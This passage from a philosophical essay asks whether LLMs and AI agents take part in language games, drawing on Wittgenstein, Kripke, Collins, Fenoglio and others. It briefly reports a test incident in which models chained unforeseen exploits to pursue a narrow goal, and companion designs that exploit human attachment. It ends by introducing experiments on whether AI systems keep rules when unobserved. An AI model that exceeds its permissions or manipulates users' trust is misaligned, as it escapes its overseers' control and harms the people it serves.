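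An LLM agent does have something to weigh against its current goal. Training has given it tendencies to finish the task, do as its user asks and avoid causing harm, and these can conflict. If it abandons a task because finishing it would mean deceiving someone, then something has counted against the goal, which never happens in a chess engine. A critic will ask whether it counted *for the agent*, or whether one trained tendency was merely stronger than another. We could ask the same question about the girl who gives up chess at eighteen, but we don't, because we already take her to be someone with a life to spend on one thing or another.

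## The view that participants must share a way of life

On the fourth view, participants in a practice must share a background way of living, and matching behaviour can't replace it. The girl who gives up chess lives much as we do. She gets bored and knows what weekends are for, so we take her to have a life she can spend on chess or on other things. Wittgenstein called this shared background a *form of life*. He used the term only a handful of times and never defined it, so his readers still disagree about how much two people must have in common to share one.

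### Agreement in judgements

In §240 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein observes that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule. They may argue about a proof, but not about which number follows 1000 in the "+2" series. In §241 an imagined opponent asks whether human agreement therefore decides what is true. Wittgenstein answers that people agree in the language they use, and that this is agreement in form of life, not in opinions. So shared opinion does not make 68 + 57 equal 125, but if people did not largely agree in what they do with the plus sign, there would be no sum to get right or wrong.

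Wittgenstein adds in §242 that communication requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions, and compares this to measuring. If everyone in a town accepted the same definition of a metre, but no two of them ever got the same length for the same table, it would be odd to say that they measure things. Similarly, the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 accepts every wording of the rule his teacher offers. One such pupil needs more lessons, but if everybody continued the series in a different way, there would be no such thing as adding 2.

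LLMs do rather well by this standard, because their judgements mostly agree with ours. A defender of the fourth view can reply that this agreement is itself conformity. An LLM's judgements match ours because its training fitted them to ours, whereas we agree with each other because we react alike and do things together. But §242 doesn't say that every speaker must come to agree in this way. Wittgenstein is describing what a language needs to exist, and a language could exist among people who react alike even if one of its speakers had reached the same judgements in another way.

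### Numbers outside arithmetic

Wittgenstein discusses machines more directly in the posthumous *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, where he asks whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagines that one came into existence by accident, and that an animal walks over its keys and makes it work out 25 × 20. The machine shows 500, but it seems strange to say that anyone or anything has multiplied. He says it is essential to mathematics that its signs also appear "in mufti" (in civilian clothes). People who multiply 25 by 20 also use the same numbers to count chairs and pay bills, and this use outside mathematics gives the signs their meaning and makes multiplying more than a game with signs.

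The numbers on a shop's calculator have a civilian use because the shopkeeper counts chairs with them, but the calculator itself never uses them that way. An LLM agent is a harder case because it can order 20 chairs for a client and complain when 19 arrive. It then uses the number much as a clerk would, although it has no use for chairs itself.

The remark doesn't help with chess. People have no use for a bishop outside the game, so a chess engine's lack of any other use for one is hardly a reason to deny that it plays chess.

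### England for two minutes

In the same book, Wittgenstein imagines a god who creates a country in the middle of a wilderness. It is an exact copy of part of England, with everything that goes on there, and it lasts two minutes. One inhabitant does exactly what a mathematician in England does while calculating. Wittgenstein asks whether we should say that this man is calculating, and whether we couldn't imagine a past and a continuation that would make us call the same two minutes something quite different. For example, the man might have been copying a pattern for a carpet.

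The copy matches the original in every movement and, presumably, in every brain cell. If the man isn't calculating, it can only be because of what did or didn't happen before and after. Arguably he isn't, because nobody ever taught him to add and his country has no custom of adding that his answer could fit or violate. On the other hand, if the god let the country last a week, its mathematicians would within days have corrected each other's mistakes and set homework. It would then be hard to deny that they calculate, and just as hard to say when they started.

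Wittgenstein introduces the example by saying that to describe language we have to describe a practice, not something that happens once. The example supports this claim, but it is weaker evidence about an individual LLM, because an LLM produces its answers in the real England, where people have been adding for centuries. The practice there has a history, and only the LLM's share in it is in doubt. To exclude the LLM, a defender of the fourth view has to show that each participant also needs a history in the practice.

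### Salutes and greetings

The sociologist Harry Collins has tried to show this since the 1980s. His argument depends on a distinction he worked out with the philosopher Martin Kusch, and Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, restate it briefly. In a *mimeomorphic* action, repeating the same physical movement reproduces the action. A military salute is an example. In a *polimorphic* action, the movements have to change with the social context. Someone who repeats the same greeting in a different situation may seem to be joking, hostile, mad or foreign. (The spelling with an "i" recalls the Greek *polis*, because society gives these actions their shape.)

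In March 2020, for instance, offering to shake hands went within weeks from being polite to being slightly threatening. People worked out among themselves whether to nod, wave or bump elbows instead. A robot that kept offering its hand would have been greeting people the wrong way, even if it made the movement correctly.

Chess moves are closer to salutes, since the same moves are legal everywhere. Collins therefore has no objection to machines that win games with fixed rules. Dennett picked out offering a draw as the decision that connects chess to the rest of life. Such an offer is more like a greeting, because it can be gracious in one position and insulting in another.

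Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, explains why he thinks that only socialised beings can keep up with rules of this kind:

1. The rules change as society changes, and people who know them can't fully state them.
2. A list of rules is therefore incomplete when someone writes it, and soon out of date.
3. People keep up because they live among those who are changing the rules, and pick up most changes without anyone announcing them.
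4. So a system that isn't immersed in a society in this way will fall behind.

Programmers built the expert systems of the 1980s by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into code, and the first two steps explain why those systems failed. But these steps don't show that living among people is the only alternative to a list. Collins himself grants that neural networks can follow a changing society to the extent that the internet reflects the changes, so the argument now depends on how much of a form of life appears on the internet.

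Durt, in *From Calculus to Language Game*, distinguishes rigid rule-following from a creative kind that draws on bodily, mental and cultural resources together. He points out that text messages leave a great deal unsaid, which people who share a culture fill in. He therefore thought it might be easier to build a robot that looks and behaves like a human than a machine that can hold an intricate conversation by text. Engineers have since built machines that can hold such conversations, but not robots that look and behave like humans.

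### A sociologist among the physicists

Collins has tested on himself how much a person can learn from talk. In 1972 he first interviewed physicists searching for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. He could discuss their work over lunch but couldn't do a calculation, help with the apparatus or contribute to a paper. He calls this kind of fluency *interactional expertise*.

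*An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) describes two tests of it, both adapted from Turing's game but with only human participants. In the first, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered. Nine other physicists from the field then read the answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which set was his, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

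*Faking it for physicists* (2006), a news report, says Collins fooled the judges, but Collins insists that the test was no hoax and that he understood what he was saying. The physicist Orzel is less impressed, noting on his blog that the judges picked Collins's answers because they contained no mathematics, and that Collins still can't calculate what signal to expect in a detector.

By 2015 Collins had been to few of the physicists' meetings for several years, and he set up a more elaborate test to see how far his expertise had faded. A physics professor wrote eight new questions. Collins answered them, along with three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers who didn't know who had written each answer gave it one to four points, for a maximum total of 32.

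| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists unfamiliar with the work |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 |

Despite their training, the astronomers and astrophysicists did little better than the social scientists, because their jobs hadn't put them in the right conversations. The test was small, and Collins ran it himself, but the gap between 25 and 19 is hard to attribute to style, especially since the markers from outside the field saw almost no difference between any of the participants.

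Collins also marked the answers, and one of his mistakes illustrates his argument about changing rules better than the scores do. He thought that he was right and the physicists wrong about why one might build a detector underground. His reason was to avoid changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air, the accepted answer ten years earlier. Nobody had told him that physicists had since come to think that tiny ripples in the ground matter more, and that a detector must be much deeper to escape them.

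Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, conclude from such cases that an individual can acquire a complete understanding of a form of life, as far as conversation can test it, through immersion in the language alone. A group, however, creates its form of life through its language and practices together, and a group that never played tennis could not have a tennis language. Collins and Evans use this distinction to reinterpret Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion if it could talk. They attribute the difficulty to the lion's companions, who also have lion-like bodies and interests. If a lion cub had the potential for conversation, they argue, people could raise it to talk about chairs as we do, even though it has a lion's legs.

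Collins and Evans's human example is Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was almost totally disabled from birth but completely fluent. They concede that Sacks's account isn't a reliable source for their purpose. But they also tested blind people, who did much better at passing for sighted than sighted people did at passing for blind. Blind people have spent their lives talking with sighted people, and few sighted people have done the reverse.

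All this makes it harder to exclude LLMs for having no body. It also creates a difficulty for Collins, because he accepts success in conversation as evidence that he understood physics, and a current LLM could probably answer most of the eight questions well. If he wants to say that it doesn't share the physicists' form of life, he must appeal to how it learned to answer. Whether Collins himself shares that form of life is also open to doubt. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* asks what it means to learn the language of a form of life in which you can't fully take part. Collins took part in the practice of talking about gravitational wave detection, but not in the detection itself.

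### Brought up by the internet

In his 2024 paper, Collins says that LLMs come nearer to socialisation than any earlier kind of AI, but he objects that they get it from the internet and not from human societies. Children learn to speak and acquire their basic moral ideas in a family, then learn to write and study more specialised subjects at school, and some go on to join a profession. An LLM starts with written language, at a stage children reach most of the way through school.

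Collins thinks the missing first stage matters because families restrict what a child hears. Everyone around the child always calls the rattle a rattle. He speculates that this constancy teaches the child what truth is before anyone could explain it. On the internet, every opinion about rattles is available at once. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and is introduced to the world the way an LLM is. The newborn would be conscious but would have no idea what to believe. So in his view the LLM's trouble is its upbringing, whatever one thinks about consciousness. When developers later have people rank a model's answers, they are acting as surrogate parents and providing the upbringing it missed.

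Collins wrote this about the ChatGPT of 2023, which had credited him with books he never wrote. One of his reviewers thought the paper was out of date before it appeared. His examples matter less than his speculation about truth, for which he offers no experiment. He does suggest a remedy, which is to bring a machine up in a family, as researchers once tried to do with apes. The machine would need to follow speech and recognise objects, and he thinks this no longer seems out of reach.

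A follow-up, *More problems of large language models* (2026), sorts the failures of LLMs into 13 kinds and traces them to one main cause, where the models get their information. Collins and Thorne apply the same idea to science, where new knowledge starts in talk within small, closed groups of experts, and LLMs don't take part in that talk. In 1996, for example, the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that claimed evidence for his earlier discoveries. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. The paper looked respectable enough to pass a preprint server's automatic screening, but the community had stopped taking Weber seriously, and no journal had reported this.

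They add that an LLM placed among these physicists would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. But Collins lacks one too, and he passed the test, so people can apparently talk physics without that apprenticeship, though doing physics may require it.

Collins and Thorne's own experiment varies a well-known puzzle. A game-show host hides a car in one of three boxes and a goat in each of the others. A contestant chooses box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens C to show a goat. Switching to B raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. Collins and Thorne moved the game to the aftermath of an apocalypse and asked whether the contestant should switch. In April 2025, all 20 LLMs they tried recommended switching. All ten people whose replies they used considered that survivors might prefer a goat, which would make it better to stay with A.

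This is a nice example of something that people know from living and the puzzle doesn't mention. But Collins and Thorne set aside four of the 14 people who replied. Two disputed the original solution, and two gave an answer with no explanation and may never have thought about the value of goats. The models are also old by now. Collins and Thorne expected LLMs to get the puzzle right within a year or two, because people would write about it. This makes their view hard to test, since they can attribute any failure to the missing upbringing and any later success to what people have written.

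### Small jobs for newcomers

The anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger offered a different account of how people come to share a practice in *Situated Learning* (1991). They studied apprenticeships, including those of tailors in Liberia. An apprentice tailor began with the last steps of making a garment, such as sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs. Later he learned to sew the pieces together, and then to cut the cloth. His first jobs were small and mistakes did little harm, but he was doing real work on clothes that a customer would wear. Lave and Wenger call this *legitimate peripheral participation*. On their account, the apprentice takes part in the practice from his first task, and becomes a full member by taking on more of the work and responsibility for it.

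Real work isn't enough by itself. Lave and Wenger also describe apprentice butchers in American supermarkets, some of whom wrapped meat where they couldn't watch the butchers cutting it. These apprentices were useful to the shop but learned little of the trade.

An AI assistant on a software team fits the beginning of this story well. It corrects a small error or writes a test, and the team uses the result. Teams that once let an assistant complete a single line of code now give it whole repairs. But the apprentice who cuts the cloth is the same person who earlier sewed on the buttons, whereas the assistant normally learns nothing lasting from the small jobs, and the one that gets the bigger job is often a different model that its developer trained elsewhere. One could treat the series of models as the learner, or give the assistant a file of notes about the project. The notes would help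 it do the work, as they would help a temporary replacement, but the apprentice also comes to think of himself as a tailor and to care what other tailors think of his seams.

Lave and Wenger noticed a tension in every apprenticeship, because newcomers both keep a practice going and replace the people who taught them. An AI assistant can replace people, but it is less clear that it keeps the practice going, especially if it takes over the small jobs that human newcomers used to start with.

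### What friends do with a bad suggestion

The philosopher Ondřej Beran is interested in what people share when they talk, even when they barely understand each other. In *Alone Together* (2026), he describes trying to get ChatGPT to recommend songs with a quality he calls "melancholic euphoria". He gave examples and rephrased the request several times. ChatGPT produced definitions and plausible lists, and in one conversation it suggested "Rebellion (Lies)" by Arcade Fire, which seemed to him to miss the point.

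He admits that the request was unfair, because he can't define the quality himself. His position is a little like that of the diarist in §258 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, who writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. Neither the diarist nor anyone else can check the entries, so whatever seems right to him is right, and "right" has no meaning here. If "melancholic euphoria" works like "S", no answer could have been correct.

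Yet Beran has this conversation successfully with friends. If a friend suggested "Rebellion (Lies)", he would laugh at it, and they would put on another record. Sometimes they find one that both recognise as just the thing, although neither could say why. He thinks this is possible because friends trust each other to be trying to make sense. He follows the philosopher Olli Lagerspetz in taking trust to be something that runs through all the ways people treat each other, rather than a feeling. He takes this trust for granted with a friend and treats the unclear phrase as a passing difficulty, but he begins in doubt with ChatGPT, and the phrase looks like a symptom. ChatGPT can print a request to be clearer, but Beran thinks such a request urges him to be clearer only if it comes from someone he can regard as knowing what such an experience is like.

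Beran says that he is describing our present concepts and attitudes, and that he has no hypothesis about what chatbots lack or will be able to do. He allows that people might build trust with them, though he doubts that it would ever be exactly like trust between humans. His argument therefore can't show that a machine is unable to take part in conversation.

Beran's account may not even describe everyone's present attitudes. He calls his evidence anecdotal, and other people confide in chatbots for months and grieve when a company withdraws them. He mentions the philosopher Williams, who regards treating a chatbot as a person as a derivative, "parasitic" case of the attitude we have to each other. Even if Williams is right, if trust consists in how people act, these users' trust needs an explanation other than confusion, and Beran's account doesn't supply one.

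### Does the view favour humans by definition?

If "form of life" just means human life, then by definition machines can't share one. Critics of the fourth view suspect that its case against machines rests on this definition. Beran cites Abdel-Rahman, who uses Wittgenstein to attack what he describes as unjustified anthropocentric imagery in Brandom's and Noam Chomsky's criticism of AI.

The charge doesn't fit Collins, who would accept a talking lion as a participant if it had the right upbringing. He requires participants to have been brought up in a society, and at present only humans (and to some extent their pets) have been. But this raises the question of why the upbringing should matter once its results are in place, and whether we really demand it of people.

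The view can easily account for small children. A one-year-old shares few judgements with her parents, but she looks where they look and cries when they leave. She doesn't yet share their form of life, but she is growing into it, and they treat her as someone who is.

Migrants are a harder case for this view. Suppose a woman moves from Osaka to Lisbon at 40 and bows when her neighbours expect a kiss on each cheek. If a form of life is a local culture, she doesn't yet share theirs, but she can play chess with a stranger the afternoon she arrives. If it is human life in general, she has always shared it, and the view can't explain why she takes so long to learn the greetings. The sensible answer is that practices differ in how much their participants must share. Chess requires very little, greeting requires a good deal, and comforting a widow perhaps requires more than anyone could list. But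 then an LLM may share enough to take part in some practices and not others, and the idea of a form of life no longer settles the question for all practices at once.

People with atypical upbringings are the hardest cases for the view. Madeleine learned about most of the world from other people's descriptions. Temple Grandin, an American animal scientist who is autistic, told Sacks that she often felt like an anthropologist on Mars. Over the years she had built up a library of remembered scenes, which she consulted to predict what people would do next, where others just react. If taking part requires the usual reactions, acquired in the usual way, she takes part in much less than she seems to. That conclusion is plainly wrong, since she has taught students and argued with colleagues for decades.

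So a defender of the view has to accept unusual routes into a form of life, and can't reject an LLM merely because its route was unusual. The remaining difference is in their relationships with other people. Madeleine and Grandin each spent a lifetime among particular people who knew them, put up with their mistakes and changed some habits to accommodate them. An LLM talks to far more people than either of them ever met, but hardly any of those people have had to accommodate it.

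## The view that the community decides who takes part

Other people accepted Madeleine and Grandin. On the fifth view, that acceptance made the two women participants, because the community of practitioners decides who takes part in a practice and no further fact could make its decision wrong. The usual model for this view is Kripke's solution to his own puzzle, although he was thinking of human speakers.

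### Agreement and acceptance

Kripke concedes that no fact about a grocer makes it true that he means plus and not quus. He asks instead when other people may say that the grocer means plus, and what use they have for saying it. He answers that they may say it as long as the grocer's answers agree with theirs often enough, and that saying it is useful because it goes with relying on him to add up their bills. If the grocer gives 5 for 68 + 57, they correct him, and if he never improves, they stop saying that he means plus and shop elsewhere. For Kripke, people's agreement about sums is the reason we say they have grasped addition, and not, as we tend to think, the result of their having grasped it.

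Therefore, nobody follows a rule if we consider them in isolation. Kripke allows that Robinson Crusoe may follow rules alone on his island, but he thinks that when we say he does, we take Crusoe into our community and judge him by its criteria.

We could judge a machine as we judge the grocer, by whether its answers agree with ours. An LLM that gives 125 for 68 + 57 agrees with us about sums, and it mostly agrees with us about what follows from what. If agreement is enough for acceptance, we can say that the LLM adds, even though it lacks an inner fact of meaning plus, because the grocer lacks one too.

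A critic of machines can use the same account to exclude them. A pocket calculator agrees with us about sums more reliably than any person does, but nobody has accepted it into the community. When it gives a wrong answer, we replace the battery rather than tell it that it has failed to grasp addition. On this reading, acceptance by the community makes someone a participant, and agreement is only an occasion for accepting them. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about DeepMind's Go program. It finds that function accounts for everything essential to meaning *within* the game, but argues that on a Wittgensteinian understanding AlphaGo does not play Go, because it lacks the shared public practice. If acceptance is what makes someone a participant, though, the honorary ranks that Go associations have given to a program may count against this conclusion.

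Kripke didn't have to choose between the two readings, because agreement and acceptance normally occur together in humans. Adults correct a child's sums because they already expect her to add one day, and their corrections bring her answers into agreement with theirs. With machines, either agreement or acceptance can occur without the other.

### A position rather than a capability

Enzo Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, puts all the weight on acceptance. In *Asymmetric Communication*, he grants that people communicate with LLMs. He follows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom communication is complete when the receiver understands an utterance, whatever went on in the sender, and Elena Esposito, who extended this idea to algorithms. But an utterance can enter a conversation in this way without anyone standing behind it. To explain what makes some utterances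 correct or justified, Fenoglio turns to Brandom's scorekeeping, which he thinks only the human side does. He describes three conditions:

- People alone enforce correctness, by criteria from practices that the LLM doesn't inhabit.
- People alone bear accountability. If someone acts on an LLM's output, the legal and other consequences fall on those who endorsed the output and deployed the system.
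- An output has only the standing that people give it. If nobody reads it, it has none, and if a reader rejects it, the rejection is the reader's move.

Fenoglio calls these conditions structural because they hold however capable the system is, though they are easier to forget when a model is more fluent. He applies this even to evidence that LLMs can report on their own internal states. In one experiment he cites, a researcher injected the representation of a concept into a model's activations and found that the model's ability to report it was limited and very unreliable. For Fenoglio, even a perfectly reliable report could fail to be a commitment, because undertaking a commitment means holding a position in which others can challenge and sanction you, and you bear the consequences if they withdraw your entitlement. He writes that "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion."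 According to him, Marie Theresa O'Connor's *AIs as fellow participants in the language game* (2025) also concludes that behaviour alone can't settle whether LLMs are fellow participants.

A driving licence is a position in this sense. A 15-year-old may drive her uncle's truck around his farm more skilfully than most adults, but only the licensing authority can make her a licensed driver. If taking part in a practice is like holding a licence, Fenoglio is right that no test of performance can detect it. But the girl is driving even without a licence, so he needs a reason to compare participation with holding a licence rather than with driving. He gives Kripke's reason, that no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as following a rule correctly. This is equally true of an isolated grocer. It suggests that one has to belong to a community to follow a rule, but it doesn't explain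 how anyone comes to belong.

### Whether the conditions are permanent

Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the position they now lack. He rules out only that a machine could cross the line "from its own side". This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the conditions follow from what participation in a language game requires, because then no institution could change them. He could resolve the tension by separating two claims. The first is that a participant must hold a position among others who can call it to account, which may be a permanent requirement. The second is that *only people* hold such positions, which would then be a fact about present arrangements. All three of his conditions include this second claim.

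The first condition already seems to have exceptions. Automated tests reject a programmer's code before any colleague has seen it, and a student may rewrite a paragraph because an LLM marked it as unclear. Fenoglio can reply that people set the standards and chose to rely on the LLM. But a new examiner also applies standards that she didn't set, and her marks count only because the school chose to rely on her. She differs from the LLM in that the school can hold her accountable for careless marking, but the second condition already covers that difference.

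The third condition is partly true of people too, since a person's letter changes nobody's score if it is lost in the post. Human correspondents do take up each other's letters, so the condition separates an LLM from a correspondent if nothing the LLM does with a message counts as taking it up, which is part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

Fenoglio also considers programs that exchange messages no human ever reads. He calls this a signal-processing pipeline, which has no meaning until somebody interprets the result. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) disagrees in the case of two agents that develop their own signals in training. It argues that the partner agents are the "others" whom Wittgenstein's account requires, and that the reward gives them a public criterion of correctness because miscommunication lowers the reward. It identifies the agents' form of life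 with their shared architecture, learning history and goal. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* also argues that the reward for a joint task supplies the practice. Fenoglio could answer that the standard is still a human one, since experimenters choose the reward.

Commercial exchanges are harder for him to explain. Suppose two companies sign a contract that makes any price their programs agree on binding. Once the programs agree on a price, one company owes the other money, even if nobody has read the exchange. The managers who signed the contract gave the exchange its standing in advance. The standing therefore comes from people, but they don't have to take up each output first.

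The second condition matters most. Fenoglio discusses an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models pursuing a narrow goal in a test chained together exploits nobody had foreseen. He points out that people had set the goal and the permissions, and that human institutions detected the breach, contained it and answered for it. This fairly describes who answers at present. Communities have already made some strange arrangements, however, and whether a system could ever answer for its own actions depends partly on what they are able to arrange.

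### Ships, robots and a river

Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship. If the owners don't come forward to defend it and settle the claim, the court can order the sale of the ship or its cargo to pay for the harm. Courts treat the ship as the defendant because ships can do great damage while their owners are far away or hidden behind shell companies. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious.

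In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for AI agents. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, anyone looking for the responsible person will find nobody. A court that could treat the agent as a legal person could seize its funds or stop it from operating.

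On their account, personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign, often to solve practical problems. They take the idea of a bundle from work by the political economist Elinor Ostrom and a colleague, who showed that property rights can be held separately. Someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. Similarly, a society could hold an AI liable for its contracts without giving it a vote. One of their sketches is a "Chartered Autonomous Entity", which may own property, make contracts and continue indefinitely, and which must keep to its mandate, be transparent, maintain itself and avoid systemic harm. They ask which obligations it would be useful to give an AI, and refuse to list the qualities it must have to be a person.

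The main practical difficulty is enforcing sanctions. Unlike a human debtor, who can't easily acquire a new body and new acquaintances, a program can copy itself and start again under another name. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest that AI agents should have to register. The register could give each agent a permanent identity, or tie it to supervisors and peers who share the consequences if it does harm. They also cite an argument that agents should be able to own property, because threats deter only those who have something to lose. A court could empty an agent's account without settling the question a defender of the third view would raise, which is whether losing money is bad *for the agent*.

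These proposals suggest that Fenoglio's second condition could change. He might reply that a court that seizes an agent's funds is acting on an object, and that the real parties are people. This is plausible for ships, since the owners lose money when a court sells one, but less plausible for an agent without an owner. On the other hand, paying damages is not the same as answering for what one did, since a court can also collect damages by selling a ship, which cannot explain why it left the channel.

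Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, two philosophers of technology, defend a more general idea, which they call a relational approach to moral standing. On this approach, a being's standing comes from its relations with others. A pig that has a name and sleeps in the kitchen, for example, gets care that an equally clever pig on a farm does not. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel reject the usual view that we should find out whether a being has the right property, such as consciousness, before deciding how to treat it. They object that philosophers disagree about which property matters and can't observe the usual candidates directly. In ordinary life, we respond to others long before settling such questions.

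Gunkel gives the example, which Leibo and colleagues repeat, of American soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq who gave the robots in their units names and battlefield promotions, mourned them and risked their lives to protect them. The soldiers did this even though they knew the robots couldn't suffer. Gunkel attributes their behavior to the social environment that the soldiers and the robots had created together. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) applies a related idea to future AI agents with bodies. People who share their surroundings with such an agent and get to know it well might start to regard it as conscious and speak of it that way, though they might not.

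None of this quite amounts to taking part, since a robot can receive a promotion without ever giving an order. In 2017, New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which local Māori regard as an ancestor. The river now has rights, so it is something like a member of the legal community, but guardians have to speak for it. Leibo and colleagues adopt Haugeland's definition of a person as an actor who takes part in politics and in a community, and they say that a community's recognition depends on keeping to its norms. The river doesn't fit either idea well. It does fit their claim that societies give rights and duties for reasons of their own. That claim seems right about membership, since a community can give rights and duties to whatever it likes, but whether it can also make something a participant is a separate question.

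### Pretending that a chatbot speaks

People may also treat something as a participant without accepting it as one. Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that we do this with chatbots. According to most theories of meaning, a chatbot's output is meaningless, because nobody intended anything by it, or because the system follows no conventions or lacks the right connections to the world. Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory resolves this conflict by arguing that the output is *literally* meaningless but *fictionally* meaningful.

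He relies on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. When children declare that the floor is lava, the players are supposed to imagine that it is. The carpet is what Walton calls a prop, because its real edge determines where it is safe to step in the game. A banana can serve as the dagger that kills Caesar, whatever the farmer intended, and text can likewise serve as speech even though nobody meant anything by it. We can also use props to learn about the real world. Someone who tells us that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot invites us to imagine a boot, and we learn where the town is.

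Mallory uses this account to defend a famous victim of an early chatbot. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that parodied a psychotherapist by repeating what patients said and asking questions such as how it made them feel. His secretary had watched him work on it for months. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took such reactions as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was imagining. She could rationally imagine that the program was an intelligent being while believing that it wasn't, whereas she couldn't rationally believe both. (He doesn't claim that nobody is ever deluded about a chatbot, and he limits the theory to the chatbots that existed when he wrote.)

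If he is right, a whole country could talk to chatbots as if they were speakers without making any of them speakers. The fifth view therefore needs a way to tell acceptance from pretence. When children play shop and pay with buttons, nobody thinks the buttons are money. But if the baker starts to accept buttons for bread, and the carpenter accepts them from the baker, the buttons are money, whatever anyone imagines, because using them now has consequences outside the game.

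By this test, most of our dealings with chatbots still look like make-believe, or at least like using an instrument. People follow a chatbot's directions to the station, but Mallory can explain this in the same way as the boot. Some users even resent a chatbot for lying to them, demand an apology and feel better when they get one. But these reactions have no consequences for the chatbot, and a user harmed by the lie has to take it up with a company.

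Mallory would presumably deny that speaking could become real in the way the buttons did. Buttons can become money because all it takes to be money is to be accepted as payment. If speaking requires an intention, acceptance can't supply one, just as a village can't make a toadstool edible by agreeing that it is food. *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User* (2024) draws a similar distinction, but between taking part and having feelings or sentience. It grants that AI systems take part alongside humans in *digital* language-games, but denies that feelings or sentience follow from this, even if a system mastered language completely.

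### When a community is wrong

Communities seem to make mistakes about who takes part. Aristotle thought that women and slaves were incapable of taking part in the moral and political life of the city. From the late nineteenth century, many schools for deaf children banned signing, and hearing people widely regarded it as mere gesture. In 1960, the linguist William Stokoe published an analysis showing that American signers were using a language with its own structure. Signers were already talking to one another before hearing people recognized that they were.

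A defender of the fifth view can answer that the signers had a community and accepted each other all along. This seems true. But if any group can admit its own participants, it can admit too many. Suppose a village consults a wooden idol. People put questions to it, and a priest reads the answers from the smoke that drifts past its face. The villagers sincerely thank the idol, blame it and complain that it has broken a promise. If their acceptance were enough, the idol would take part in conversation, even though the priest supplies all the answers.

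The makers of chatbots can also produce acceptance deliberately. Leibo and colleagues warn about designs that exploit our habit of treating things as persons. A companion program may have a stable personality, remember birthdays and relatives' names, and even seem to need rest, which can elicit the care people give to children. If acceptance determined who takes part, a design team could make a program a participant by giving it such features.

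Kripke's own account is more cautious than the view it inspired. He describes when people may *say* that someone means plus, subject to correction by others. He doesn't say that the right answer to 68 + 57 is whatever most people give. On this account, the villagers may have been entitled to say that the idol talks, and we are entitled to deny it. But then a community's decision can be wrong, unless "wrong" means only that somebody else, or the same community later, decides differently.

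Leibo and colleagues reject the charge of relativism. They hold that people can criticise one set of norms by appealing to another, or by showing what harm it does, without a standpoint outside every culture. The villagers could notice, for example, that the idol's advice keeps ruining the harvest. This is a reasonable account of how communities change their minds, but it fits badly with their own principle that any theory which declares most people irrational or immoral is untenable. An abolitionist in a society where most people approved of slavery held such a theory. Leibo and colleagues could describe her as proposing a more useful norm, but slavery was useful to the people with the power to decide, and they admit that their approach doesn't resolve struggles over power.

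Fenoglio concedes that communities can stabilise error and manipulation as well as truth. He says he only identifies where standing comes from, without assuming that people confer it well. But this leaves it unclear what Aristotle got wrong. If no behaviour can show that someone holds a position in a practice, then the women of Athens could not have shown it by arguing well. Fenoglio might say that the women shared a human form of life and LLMs don't. He would then be relying on the fourth view, and there would be an independent standard for judging the community's decision.

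A better reply is that communities can be wrong by their own standards. The men of Athens accepted each other as reasoners because they gave reasons and answered objections. Women and slaves did the same in front of them every day, so excluding them was inconsistent. The villagers would think little of a human adviser who fell silent whenever the priest was ill, but they excuse the same silence in the idol. This reply explains both wrongful exclusion and wrongful acceptance without a standpoint outside all communities. However, it also means that acceptance alone no longer decides who takes part. Acceptance has to respond to how a candidate does on tests that the community applies to everyone else, and those tests could be applied to a machine too.

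Some practices leave the decision to the community. A well-informed twelve-year-old who puts a marked ballot in the box has not voted, because she doesn't yet have the right to vote. Similarly, a bystander cannot sentence a thief to prison, because he lacks the authority. Fenoglio's argument holds as it stands for such practices, since no competence makes up for lacking the required position. Chess is different, because two strangers can play in the park without anyone's permission. Conversation is mostly like chess in this respect, but some moves in it, such as making a promise, count for little unless others are prepared to hold the speaker to them.

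When people decide whether to trust a newcomer with a position of this second kind, they consider more than whether the newcomer gets the answers right. Club members choosing a treasurer will want to know that his sums are right, but also whether he obeys a rule that keeps him from the money when he thinks nobody will check.

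## Experiments on whether AI systems treat rules as binding

Researchers have run tests on AI systems comparable to a club leaving its cash box unlocked to learn something about a would-be treasurer. The results matter more to some of the five views than to others.

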